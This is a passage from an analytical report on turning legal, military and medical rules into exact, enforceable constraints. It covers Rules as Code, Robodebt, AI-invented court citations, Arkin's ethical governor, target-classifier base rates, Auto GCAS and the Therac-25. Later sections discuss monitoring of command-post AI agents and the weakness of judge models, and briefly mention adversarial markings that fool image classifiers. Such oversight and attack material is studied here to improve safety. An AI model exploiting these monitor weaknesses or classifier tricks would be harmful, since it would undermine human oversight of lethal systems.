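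They found such problems by trial and error, and often had to rewrite early rules when a later section changed what a term meant. They compared their encoding to the axioms of a mathematical theory. Mathematicians can rigorously derive theorems from axioms, but they have no equally rigorous way to show that the axioms are the right ones. Similarly, a verifier can prove that software obeys an encoded statute, but not that the encoding captures the statute's meaning.

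Governments have since taken up the idea under the name Rules as Code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), New Zealand's Better Rules programme began the practice in 2018, the year Denmark started requiring new legislation to be "digital-ready". In 2020, the Australian state of New South Wales translated a regulation on community gaming into code, which its consumer agency used to build a compliance tool. The French public finance administration has encoded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language that Merigoux and colleagues designed for statutes. Catala lets a programmer write a general rule and attach exceptions to it, much as legislators do.

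Most of this work concerns taxes, benefits and other calculations. *The Legislative Recipe* (2021) concludes that the legislation best suited to coding has an inherently mathematical structure. Engineers can therefore expect exact specifications for some rules legal software must follow, such as filing deadlines and court fees. But success with tax law is weak evidence that anyone could encode a lawyer's duty not to mislead.

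### When different people encode the same statute

If a statute had one obvious translation into code, people working separately would produce much the same program. Witt and colleagues tested this by having three legally trained people encode sections of Australia's Copyright Act. *An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* repeated the exercise with two groups of four people and compared the results. The researchers had trained the participants in a step-by-step method.

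| Experiment | Conditions | Terms in common | Rules in common | Rules in common after matching equivalent wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues | Working alone | 4% | 0% | 17% |
| Witt and colleagues | After agreeing on key terms | 58% | 1% | 39% |
| Two trained groups | Without monitoring | 47% | 18% | 38% |
| Two trained groups | With monitoring | 89% | 87% | 97% |

The lowest figures exaggerate the legal disagreement because two coders can express the same rule differently, for example by writing "research or study" as one condition or as two. Even after the researchers cleaned up such differences, coders working alone in the first experiment shared only about a sixth of their rules.

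Close monitoring almost eliminated the differences, which suggests that a team with common conventions can encode a long statute consistently. But researchers who supervise both groups may lead them to the same mistake. The groups also encoded different sections with and without monitoring, so some of the improvement may be due to how hard the sections were. The second experiment has not been peer reviewed, and both experiments were very small.

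Agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), which uses language models for the encoding, points out that only courts can give an authoritative interpretation, and that they do so only for provisions that come up in a dispute. The rest of a statute has no official interpretation to check the code against. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers increasingly doubt the value of translating law literally into code.

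### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows the damage software can do by following the wrong reading of a rule. The government used it to look for people who had been overpaid welfare. A person's entitlement depended on their income each fortnight, but the software took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year.

Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Their annual income was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat them as having earned an unreported $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt they did not owe.

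The scheme raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and a class action over them ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. The arithmetic was simple and the software did it correctly. Engineers could have used the averaging formula as the specification and proved that the program met it in every case. That proof would have made the scheme look more trustworthy, but the debts would still have been unlawful.

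A caseworker who misread the rule would have harmed only the people whose files they handled, whereas the software repeated the error for everyone whose income varied. But anyone who could see the formula could identify the error and correct it in one place. A language model might misapply the same rule for only some claimants, which would make the mistake harder to find.

Certification does not prevent such errors either. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of ambiguity in Italian electoral law, describes a case in New South Wales. The law was unclear about which transfer of votes counted as the "last" one when several candidates won seats at the same count. The official specification's written description contradicted its pseudocode, a step-by-step outline of the program. The certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election.

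### Which parts of candour software can check

Lawyers owe courts a duty of candour, which forbids them to mislead a judge about the facts or the law. No program can check the whole duty, but it can check parts of it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, sorts AI's mistakes by what would catch them. Applied to a single citation, with quotations added, her approach gives four questions:

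| Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | A search of a register |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | A comparison with the text of the judgment |
| Is it still good law? | A citator, which tracks how later courts have treated a case |
| Does it support the argument? | A careful reading |

The first two questions have exact answers. Free Law Project, the US non-profit for which Hicks writes, has a free service that checks every citation in a brief against the more than 18 million in its CourtListener database and flags those it cannot find. The service only warns its users, but a law firm could build it into a runtime enforcer that holds back any brief with an unresolved flag.

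Software that checks legal citations has to compare case names as well as the volume and page where a judgment appears, because an invented case may carry the volume and page of a real one. The software will also block some genuine cases, because no register is complete, so lawyers need a way to clear them. When it checks quotations, it has to allow for marked omissions and changes. Even an exact match can mislead if the words come from a dissenting judge.

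Determining whether a judgment is still good law is harder, because a later court may narrow a decision without overturning it. Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it on examples that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

The last question has the same open texture as Hart's rule about vehicles in the park. Suppose a brief cites a case about a delayed flight to support a claim about a delayed train. Whether the case helps depends on why the court ruled as it did and on whether the difference between flights and trains matters. A language model can offer an opinion, but it will sometimes be wrong, so it can filter out some bad citations but can't prove that the rest are sound. Even if each of a brief's twenty citations independently has only a 2% chance of misdescribing its case after review, the brief has a 33% chance of containing at least one such error.

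### Invented cases in court

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers over a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Charlotin counts ten of them in *AI Hallucination Cases*, his database of decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI invented. The database also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. It contained about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). It grew by about five decisions a day between those dates, although some additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found later. Most of the cases involve people without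 a lawyer, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors in such cases. According to Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were citations of cases that do not exist, 20% were false quotations, and 26% misrepresented real cases. Simple lookup could have caught the first two types, which make up nearly three quarters of the errors.

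Lookup would probably catch a much smaller share of all the errors in filings than of those in the database, which includes only errors that a court noticed. A judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a case does not exist, but has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument, so courts are likely to miss more misdescribed cases than invented ones. As more lawyers check that their cases exist, misdescribed cases should also make up a growing share of the remaining errors.

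Courts are beginning to require citation checks. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule that requires verification that the authorities cited in a filing "exist and are accurately cited". A lookup can confirm that an authority exists, but it may not be enough to confirm that the citation is accurate if "accurately" includes describing what the case decided.

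Judges' orders need the same checks. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes a temporary order from a federal judge in Mississippi that cited a nonexistent appeal decision, misquoted legislation and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used an AI tool. In October 2026, an appeals court set aside the injunction in the case and assigned it to another judge. A citation check would have caught the invented decision, but finding the fictitious witnesses would have required searching the case's records.

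The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that helps judges research and apply the law as high-risk. Requirements for these systems, including accuracy and human oversight, apply from 2 December 2027, after legislators postponed them in 2026. The requirements do not cover tools that lawyers use to draft filings.

### Commercial research tools

Legal publishers sell research tools that search a database of real cases and then have a language model write an answer from the results. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, should make invented cases rarer. But in a peer-reviewed article cited by UNC Law Library, Magesh and colleagues (2025) found that leading tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a source that did not support it, so these answers did not necessarily contain invented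 cases. They ran their tests in 2024, and today's products may do better.

More recent evidence shows that errors persist. Charlotin lists a California decision of April 2026 in which a lawyer using LexisNexis's Protégé cited three invented cases and had to pay $2,500. In another decision the same day, a lawyer using CoCounsel, a Thomson Reuters tool, had cited one invented case and misrepresented another. These decisions cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many accurate briefs lawyers wrote with the same tools, but they do show that a firm should run its own lookup even if it pays for a specialised product.

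Hicks also describes how Harvey, a legal AI company, tested briefs written entirely by AI. Even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client did not need to give up, dropped good arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions a court had set aside. The cases they cited in making these mistakes were real, so checking that each case exists would not have caught the errors.

### Aligning AI with law

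Since language models can work with law in its original wording, some researchers want to use law to guide them. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, propose three ways to do this. An AI system could follow the legal rules that would bind a person doing the same work, such as the ban on fraudulent claims in advertising. It could use lawyers' methods of interpretation when its instructions are unclear. Developers could also borrow legal structures such as the law of agency, under which someone acting for another person must sometimes ask what that person wants.

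Kolt and colleagues argue that courts already have ways of dealing with open texture. Judges use established principles of interpretation, and their decisions become precedents that settle similar cases later. If a court rules that a mobility scooter is not a vehicle, the next judge can start from that decision when somebody brings a motorised pushchair into the park. Kolt and colleagues contrast these many decided cases with the documents AI companies write for their models, which may illustrate a principle such as fairness with only a few short scenarios. They also cite experiments by He and colleagues that used principles of legal interpretation to reduce ambiguity in the rules of an AI constitution.

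There is a good argument for using law as a source of rules, because democratic institutions make it in public and thousands of real disputes have tested its wording. But precedent settles unclear cases only one at a time, and methods of interpretation can conflict. If a law bans vehicles from a park, a judge who follows the literal text might keep an ambulance out, while one who considers the law's purpose would let it in. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of method as one that designers have to make, so two systems that both follow the law could still act differently.

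A judge's ruling settles a dispute partly because the judge has the authority to decide it. A model that applies the same methods only predicts what a judge would say, and its developers can find out how often it is right only by testing it. In practice, this approach is mostly an added constraint with a better source of rules. Kolt and colleagues allow for both formal and probabilistic guarantees, but concede that current systems cannot make some of the complex moral judgements that legal reasoning requires. They describe legal compliance as a minimum standard for good behaviour, which other alignment approaches would have to supplement.

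### Testing how exact legal rules can be

For statutes, the most useful test would compare the answers from encoded rules with actual court and tribunal decisions. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that earlier studies compared encodings with sources such as a government's own code, an official calculator or other encodings, but never with independent records of real outcomes as the law changed over time. The records must be independent of the system being tested. Robodebt's software would have scored perfectly against the debts the scheme itself issued, but not against the rulings of a tribunal that examined people's fortnightly pay.

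If encoded rules matched nearly all the decisions that were not used to build them, including difficult ones, supporters of built-in constraints could argue that their approach works for much more of the law than tax and benefits. If the rules matched only the calculations and failed wherever a word such as "reasonable" appeared, exact specifications would still be useful, but only for a small part of legal work.

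Candour could be tested in a similar way. Researchers could draw briefs at random from court records and have several experienced lawyers judge separately whether each cited case supports the claim. How often the lawyers agreed would show how exact the rule can be. If they agreed on 99 citations in 100 and a language model matched them, a firm could treat "supports the claim" as a predicate with a known error rate and block filings that failed it. If they disagreed on one citation in ten, no specification could match all their judgments, and the decision would have to stay with the lawyer who signs the brief.

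## Military AI and whether the machine can establish the facts a rule depends on

A rule against attacking hospitals, however well written, does not protect a hospital that the weapon's software misidentifies as a barracks. A military target can also be harder to verify than a legal citation. A lawyer who doubts a citation can read the judgment, but an officer who doubts that a building is an ammunition store may have only a blurred image, a week-old report and a few minutes to decide.

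### Three rules and the facts behind them

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone who plans an attack. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* explains that distinction means directing attacks only at military objects and enemy fighters. This excludes civilians and fighters who are *hors de combat*, for example because they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians. Precaution means taking all feasible steps to check the target and reduce civilian harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be protected.

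The facts behind these rules can change quickly. A school can lose its protection while fighters shoot from its windows and regain it once they leave. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected within a second. To judge proportionality, an officer also needs to know how many people are inside a building, which an overhead camera may not show.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force without human intervention after someone activates them (cited in Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy, 2025). Software in such a weapon has to establish many of the facts a rule depends on, because nobody has to look at the target between activation and attack.

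### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's ethical governor enforces these rules at runtime. The abstract of his 2007 report, reprinted in MountainRunner's *Implementation of ethical controls on robots* (2007), recommends both designing ethical constraints into a robot's behaviour from the start and suppressing unethical actions after the robot has generated them, which is the governor's role. Arkin's team named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe speeds. They had tested a prototype in simulation by 2009.

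The governor sits between the software that controls a robot's behaviour and the robot's weapons. When that software proposes a lethal action, the governor first turns sensor data, maps and mission details into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone". It then compares these statements with a list of constraints, each of which is either a prohibition or an obligation. For example, the governor forbids an attack when this condition is true:

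TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. The design keeps prohibitions from the laws of war in a long-term store and requires two-key permission to change them. It keeps the rules of engagement for a particular mission in a short-term store.

If *F*₁ to *F*ₘ are the conditions that forbid an attack and *O*₁ to *O*ₙ are the conditions that require one, the governor considers an attack only if:

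target identified ∧ ¬(*F*₁ ∨ … ∨ *F*ₘ) ∧ (*O*₁ ∨ … ∨ *O*ₙ)

The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. According to Communications of the ACM, people must supply the obligation, so the robot does not fire even on a lawful target if nobody has ordered attacks on targets of that kind.

An attack that passes this test must also be proportionate. The governor searches through the available weapons and release points for the combination that does the least damage while still destroying the target. It then compares the expected damage with a table:

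| Military importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 (highest) | High |

Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. For a real mission, whoever fills in the table makes the proportionality judgement in advance for every target of a given importance, without having seen any of them, and the software only looks up the result.

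The team published two test scenarios, in which the control software proposed attacking every enemy it identified. In one, an unmanned aircraft found enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside its kill zone. The governor classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark and blocked the attack. In the other, the aircraft found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. No rule prohibited the attack, and the rule "Enemy convoys must be engaged" required it. The governor rejected a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would have damaged the hospital, then selected one that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

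Both decisions follow correctly from the rules. But in the simulation, the map labelled the hospital and the cemetery, and the aircraft had already identified the enemy units with confidence. Arkin's team called accurate identification a major assumption of their research, one they believed engineers could eventually satisfy. The scenarios therefore tested the governor's logic but not identification, the step most likely to fail in a real war.

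### What a 95% accurate classifier gets wrong

Suppose a drone with such a governor observes 10,000 objects in and around a town, and 2% of them are lawful targets. Its classifier correctly identifies 95% of the lawful targets and 95% of everything else.

| | Marked as a target | Not marked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Everything else | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

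Only 190 of the 680 marked objects, or 28%, are lawful targets. A governor that perfectly enforced "engage only marked targets" would still permit attacks on the other 490. Further prohibitions, such as a ban on attacking hospitals shown on a map, would protect some of them.

To guard against doubtful identifications, the classifier in Arkin's design attaches a certainty score to each object, and the governor ignores objects that score below a threshold set before the mission. This works only if the score accounts for how rare lawful targets are. By Bayes' rule, when this classifier marks an object as a lawful target, the odds that it is one are multiplied by 95/5, or 19. If engineers calibrated the score on a set of images in which half showed lawful targets, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 19 to 1, so the score is 95%. Over the town, the odds start at 2 to 98 and rise only to about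 0.39 to 1, which is the 28% probability in the table. The score would still be 95%, so every marked object would pass a 90% threshold.

The share of marked objects that are lawful targets depends heavily on the conditions:

| Situation | Marked objects that are lawful targets |
|---|---|
| Half of all objects are lawful targets, as might happen with a tank column in a desert | 95% |
| The town, with 2% lawful targets | 28% |
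| The town in fog, with accuracy down to 80% | 8% |
| The town, with a second sensor that must agree and makes independent errors | 88% |
| The same, but the second sensor repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 42% |
| The town, with one sensor that is right 99.9% of the time about everything except lawful targets | 95% |

Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a target-recognition system may do very well in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, and that one trained mostly on desert data may struggle in jungle. They ask whether commanders could tolerate a 5% error rate in a system that controls a lethal weapon. With that error rate, one in twenty marked objects is a mistake in the desert example, compared with nearly three in four in the town. An army therefore cannot answer their question without knowing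 where it will use the weapon.

A human reviewer can act as the second sensor, but a reviewer who sees only the image that misled the classifier may well make the same mistake, which would bring the result closer to 42% than to 88%.

### Objections that better sensors would not answer

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots* (2011), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that the comparison with a steam engine is dangerously misleading because Arkin's design overlooks a conflict of interest that did not arise with Watt's governor. The owner of a steam engine wants the governor to work, because a runaway engine destroys itself. An army that wants to win a battle may prefer a governor that interferes less, and the army also controls the settings. Matthias concludes that this makes effective control impossible in Arkin's design.

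This objection is strongest against the mission rules and the damage table, which the army fills in itself. But "impossible" is too strong, because a state could let outside inspectors examine a written table, whereas they cannot examine a soldier's private judgement. Matthias also worries that engineers will end up regulating the ethics of war without public scrutiny or democratic control, which is a good reason to publish such tables when they don't need to be secret.

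He also argues that moral behaviour involves more than correcting departures from a set standard, because conscience and dissent are central to it. A soldier can refuse an order that every written rule permits, but the governor cannot object to its own rules, even with better sensors. In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (*Andreas Matthias im Gespräch*, 2012), he said that using autonomous war robots could be justified only in an alternative universe.

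*Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) argues against autonomous weapons even if they follow the rules of war better than people do. The law often permits an attack without requiring it, and soldiers sometimes choose not to fire. An article from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI warns that an army could program a law-abiding weapon to attack every lawful target it finds, which would turn a permission into a standing order. Arkin's governor partly avoids this because it lets the robot fire only when there is an obligation to do so. But an obligation such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" is itself a standing order, and the governor would apply it to a convoy that a tired or merciful soldier might have let pass.

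### A weapon that can only refuse

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (Galliott and Scholz, 2018) proposes a much simpler system than Arkin's governor. People would choose the target through the normal military process, and the weapon's software could only call off the attack. It would do so if it unexpectedly detected something protected in the target area, such as a red cross, a listed hospital or a signal of surrender. The software would not have to weigh proportionality or decide who is an enemy. Such weapons might prevent accidents like the paper's example of a guided bomb that is aimed at a railway bridge but hits a passenger train.

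Errors matter less in this design, because a false alarm cancels an attack instead of causing one. Suppose commanders order 10,000 strikes, 100 of them mistakenly aimed at protected sites. A detector that is right 95% of the time on both kinds of target stops 95 of the mistaken strikes and wrongly cancels 495 of the 9,900 lawful ones. Most of the cancellations are wrong, and some may put the army's own troops in danger. Even so, strikes on protected sites fall from 100 to 5.

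Commanders might check targets less carefully if they expected the weapon to catch their mistakes. In this example, the benefit would disappear only if they sent about 2,000 strikes at protected sites instead of 100. The benefit also depends on the army leaving the detector on, even though it cancels one lawful strike in twenty.

An enemy could also paint red crosses on its ammunition stores. Galliott and Scholz reply that misusing the emblem violates the law, and that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross. The weapon blocks an attack only when it detects a protected object that nobody expected, so it does not block one on a site whose emblem planners already know about and have judged false. This prevents an easy deception, but it also means that the weapon will not stop an attack when planners wrongly dismiss a real emblem.

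Small markings might also hide an emblem from the software. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which markings that looked like wear made a neural network misread a stop sign every time. Another team found that a system that first had to locate the sign in a wider scene recognised it every time. Galliott and Scholz conclude that a universal trick is hard to imagine outside the laboratory, though they call for more research. Their evidence dates from 2018 and concerns road signs, so an army would need new tests. Galliott and Scholz suggest making the code and images public so that researchers could keep attacking and improving the detector.

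The proposal protects only what the software can recognise. A red cross on a roof is distinctive, but many clinics in a war zone have no emblem and are not on any list, and the sensor cannot detect a family sheltering in a cellar. Galliott and Scholz accept that some of their constraints are much harder to implement than others.

### Facts a computer can calculate

Some military rules depend on facts that software can establish reliably. Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a tight turn or lose track of which way is up, and then fly a working aircraft into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) enforces the rule that the aircraft must not hit the ground. According to NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), the system continuously compares the aircraft's flight path with stored terrain data. If it predicts a collision, it warns the pilot. If the pilot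 does not react, it takes control, turns the aircraft and pulls it up.

A simplified calculation shows how such a system can decide. If an aircraft is descending at *v* metres per second, and a pull-up reduces that rate by *a* metres per second every second, the aircraft needs this much height to level out:

*h* = *v*² / 2*a*

At 200 metres per second, with *a* equal to 40, the aircraft needs 500 metres. If the ground is 600 metres below, the system can wait half a second before it has to act. If the terrain data may be wrong by up to 50 metres, it has to act a quarter of a second earlier. Acting much earlier would be a nuisance, because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose.

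Nobody knows how to add a similar margin to the judgement that a building is a barracks.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to pilots flying working aircraft into terrain, and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these. If so, it could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch said the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s by December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and a count of rescues does not show how often it failed to prevent a crash. Still, cases where an automatic pull-up narrowly prevented a crash are much better evidence than simulations.

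Even Auto GCAS relies on data from the mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails, a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog. Armed forces are still adopting it, and the US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

DARPA's HACMS programme, which Ammann cites in support of formal proof, dealt with whether an intruder who controls one program can take over another, a question that lies entirely inside a computer. Its teams ran the verified seL4 kernel on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird helicopter, and used programming tools that rule out common memory errors in parts of the flight software. DARPA then gave professional testers access to the systems and asked them to break in. On the helicopter,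 the testers began with control of the camera software and tried to reach the flight controls. They crashed the camera software but could not get out of its compartment.

The kernel proofs did not cover hardware faults, radio jamming or the ordinary Linux system that ran the camera. They also did not address whether the camera's pictures showed what an operator thought they showed. HACMS is strong evidence that a verified barrier can keep an attacker away from a weapon's controls, but it provides no evidence that the weapon will recognise a hospital.

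Some weapons fall between these cases. The Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) gives the example of Harpy, a munition that circles a limited area searching for enemy radars. Few civilian objects transmit like an air-defence radar, so a much larger share of its targets should be lawful than in the town example. But the signal does not show whether people live next to the radar, so someone still has to judge proportionality before launch.

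### Language models in command posts

Armed forces also use AI to recommend targets to people. cep's policy paper *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI* says the US military has integrated language models into the Maven Smart System, which helps operators identify targets and moves strikes through the approval chain. It also cites investigative reports that Israel's Habsora system recommended bombing sites, including the homes of junior operatives, faster than human analysts could. In June 2026, the US Department of War announced Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options.

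Richard and colleagues use Agent Network to introduce their August 2026 paper on how to test such systems. They identify several kinds of constraint that software can execute while an agent runs. One is a precise rule of the kind AgentSpec expresses, such as a requirement for prior authorisation of certain actions. Another is an explicit policy that engineers verify before deployment, so that a checker only has to compare each action with it. A third is a contract that the agent will satisfy with at least a stated probability. If an agent kept such a contract in 99% of runs and a headquarters ran it 200 times a day, staff should expect about two violations a day.

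They recommend using formal methods for the limits of a mission, because a goal in ordinary language is less specific than anything engineers can prove. The following examples apply that distinction to a command post:

| Rule for a command agent | Can a checker enforce it? |
|---|---|
| Send no strike request without a commander's recorded approval | Yes, if the agent cannot write to the approval record |
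| Send no drone outside the approved area | Yes, by comparing coordinates |
| Propose no target that only one source has identified | Partly: it can count reports, but two reports may repeat the same informant |
| Propose no disproportionate strike | No, because nobody has an exact test for it |

The rule about sources is especially important because agents can lose track of which facts are current. Suppose an agent recorded on Monday that a warehouse was empty, and families moved in on Tuesday. An analyst corrects the record, but another agent has already copied Monday's entry into a summary. Richard and colleagues cite research showing that such systems can keep outdated memories alongside corrected ones, and that corrections often fail to reach every copy. A checker that found "empty" in the summary would approve a strike on the warehouse without breaking any rule.

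Testing is also difficult because someone has to decide whether each step the agent took was acceptable. Developers often give this job to another language model, but Richard and colleagues report that no judge model in an expert-labelled benchmark did well on every type of task. In other research, changing an agent's written reasoning but not its actions increased judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues consider such judges useful for finding cases that people should examine, but not for certifying a system.

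### What the rules now require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy's likely countermeasures. The weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commanders intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator. With some exceptions, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fields it.

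Engineers could build the limits on time and area into a weapon, because a clock and a position sensor supply the facts they depend on. The directive lets the people who review each weapon decide what counts as "appropriate" judgement. Because it does not cover decision-support systems, an agent that only presents options to a commander can influence an attack without this review.

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN treaty on conventional weapons whose members decide by consensus. In 2023, they asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement in time for the treaty's 2026 review conference, but did not settle whether the agreement would be legally binding. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold additional consultations.

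In 2021, the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects users cannot adequately predict. It also proposed limiting where and for how long other autonomous weapons can operate, and restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. These limits would make the desert figures more relevant than the town figures, because a larger share of the objects the weapon might mark would be lawful targets. Inspectors could check a weapon's programmed limits on time and area much more easily than its ability to tell a tank from a tractor.

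### Evidence that would settle the dispute

An independent team could test whether a weapon identifies targets well enough. The team would fill a test area with vehicles, buildings and volunteers in the proportions found in a real conflict, and let opponents use camouflage and decoys. The most useful measure would be the share of objects marked as targets that were lawful targets, reported separately for each kind of terrain and weather. Overall accuracy can be misleading, because in a town where only 2% of objects were lawful targets, a classifier that never marked anything would be 98% accurate.

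By the 3/*n* rule, such a trial would need about 3,000 marks without a mistake to support a claim that fewer than one mark in a thousand is wrong. If 2% of objects were lawful targets, even a perfect classifier would have to observe about 150,000 different objects to produce that many marks. An army could use simulation to reach this number, but would then have to show that the simulated town looked enough like a real one.

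Galliott and Scholz's proposal is easier to test, because armed forces already have recordings of past strikes. Researchers could run the detector on that footage, including strikes that investigators later found had hit hospitals or aid convoys. They could then count how many of those mistaken strikes it would have stopped and how many lawful attacks it would have cancelled. If it stopped even half of the mistaken strikes and cancelled few of the others, an army would have good reason to install it without waiting for agreement on whether machines should choose targets.

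## Medical AI and whether a guarantee about the device protects the patient

A medical device can stay exactly within its limit and still harm the patient. Medicine should still be the easiest of the three fields in which to turn a guarantee about a machine into safety for a person, because a hospital can weigh a patient and read the label on a drug bag, while an army may have to guess what a building contains from a blurred image.

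### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. Hospitals had installed only eleven of the machines.

An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits that monitored the electron beam, and mechanical interlocks that kept the machine from operating unsafely. The hardware could work without the computer, which only added convenience. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for safety and decided not to duplicate all the older protections.

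The Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared some software routines. After the Therac-25 accidents, related faults turned up in the Therac-20's software too, but they had injured nobody because that machine still had hardware interlocks. Nobody had proved a theorem about the interlocks, but they were a built-in constraint because they limited the machine whatever its software did.

AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, partly on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justification. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would have needed about 300 billion treatments without a failure to support that figure. The accidents depended on the operator's actions within very short intervals, and thousands of hours of use in factories and hospitals had not exposed the faults.

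AECL's repairs to the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, support the critics of patching. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the company blamed a faulty switch, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch and claimed that safety had improved by a factor of 100,000, but more overdoses followed. AECL found a software error in 1986, and a different one caused the overdose of January 1987.

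The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then concluded that nobody could rely on the software alone. AECL added several protections, including a hardware circuit that detected unsafe radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems were gone, but he was confident the new hardware and software protections would prevent another catastrophe.

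The new circuit responded to the radiation itself, which mattered because the machine's original dose sensors could not cope with the intense beam and had indicated a low dose during an overdose. Leveson and Turner advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control. In *The Therac-25*, a review written thirty years after the accidents, Leveson adds that software often controls the hardware backups that remain, so these backups may fail together with the software they are meant to check.

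According to Leveson and Turner, most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation that nobody considered, rather than from coding errors like those in the Therac-25. As with Robodebt, a proof about the code would not catch these mistakes.

### What engineers proved about an infusion pump

Manufacturers recalled infusion pumps 87 times from 2005 through 2009, according to FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*. FDA researchers started a project to publish reference designs that manufacturers could use to check their own software. One design was for a pump that lets patients press a button for an extra dose of pain relief, called a bolus.

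Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, a team that included FDA staff, translated this design by hand into timed automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions with clocks. They then checked the result with a model checker called UPPAAL. One requirement forbids a bolus while the pump is testing itself after power-on. In simplified form, the checker had to prove:

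A□ ¬(self-test in progress ∧ bolus requested)

Here A□ means "at every point of every run". The model had more than 50 states and 100 transitions. Kim and colleagues let the simulated surroundings send any input at any moment, so the proofs hold no matter which buttons people press.

The reference design came with 97 safety requirements, and the team proved 20 of them:

| Result | Requirements | Example |
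|---|---|---|
| Proved in the model | 20 | Issue an alert if a pause lasts too long |
| Exact enough to prove, but the model lacked the detail | 23 | After a fault, stop without finishing the current pump stroke |
| Not suitable for formal proof, but open to checking in the finished pump | 31 | Put the date and time on each log entry |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Keep interruptions at low flow rates "minimal" |

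Some of the proofs cover less than the original requirement. The pump must sound an alarm when its calculated drug volume falls to a set level, but the component that calculates the volume was outside the model. The team therefore proved only that the alarm sounds once that component signals a low volume. If the component miscalculates, the pump could run dry without sounding the alarm, and the proof would still hold.

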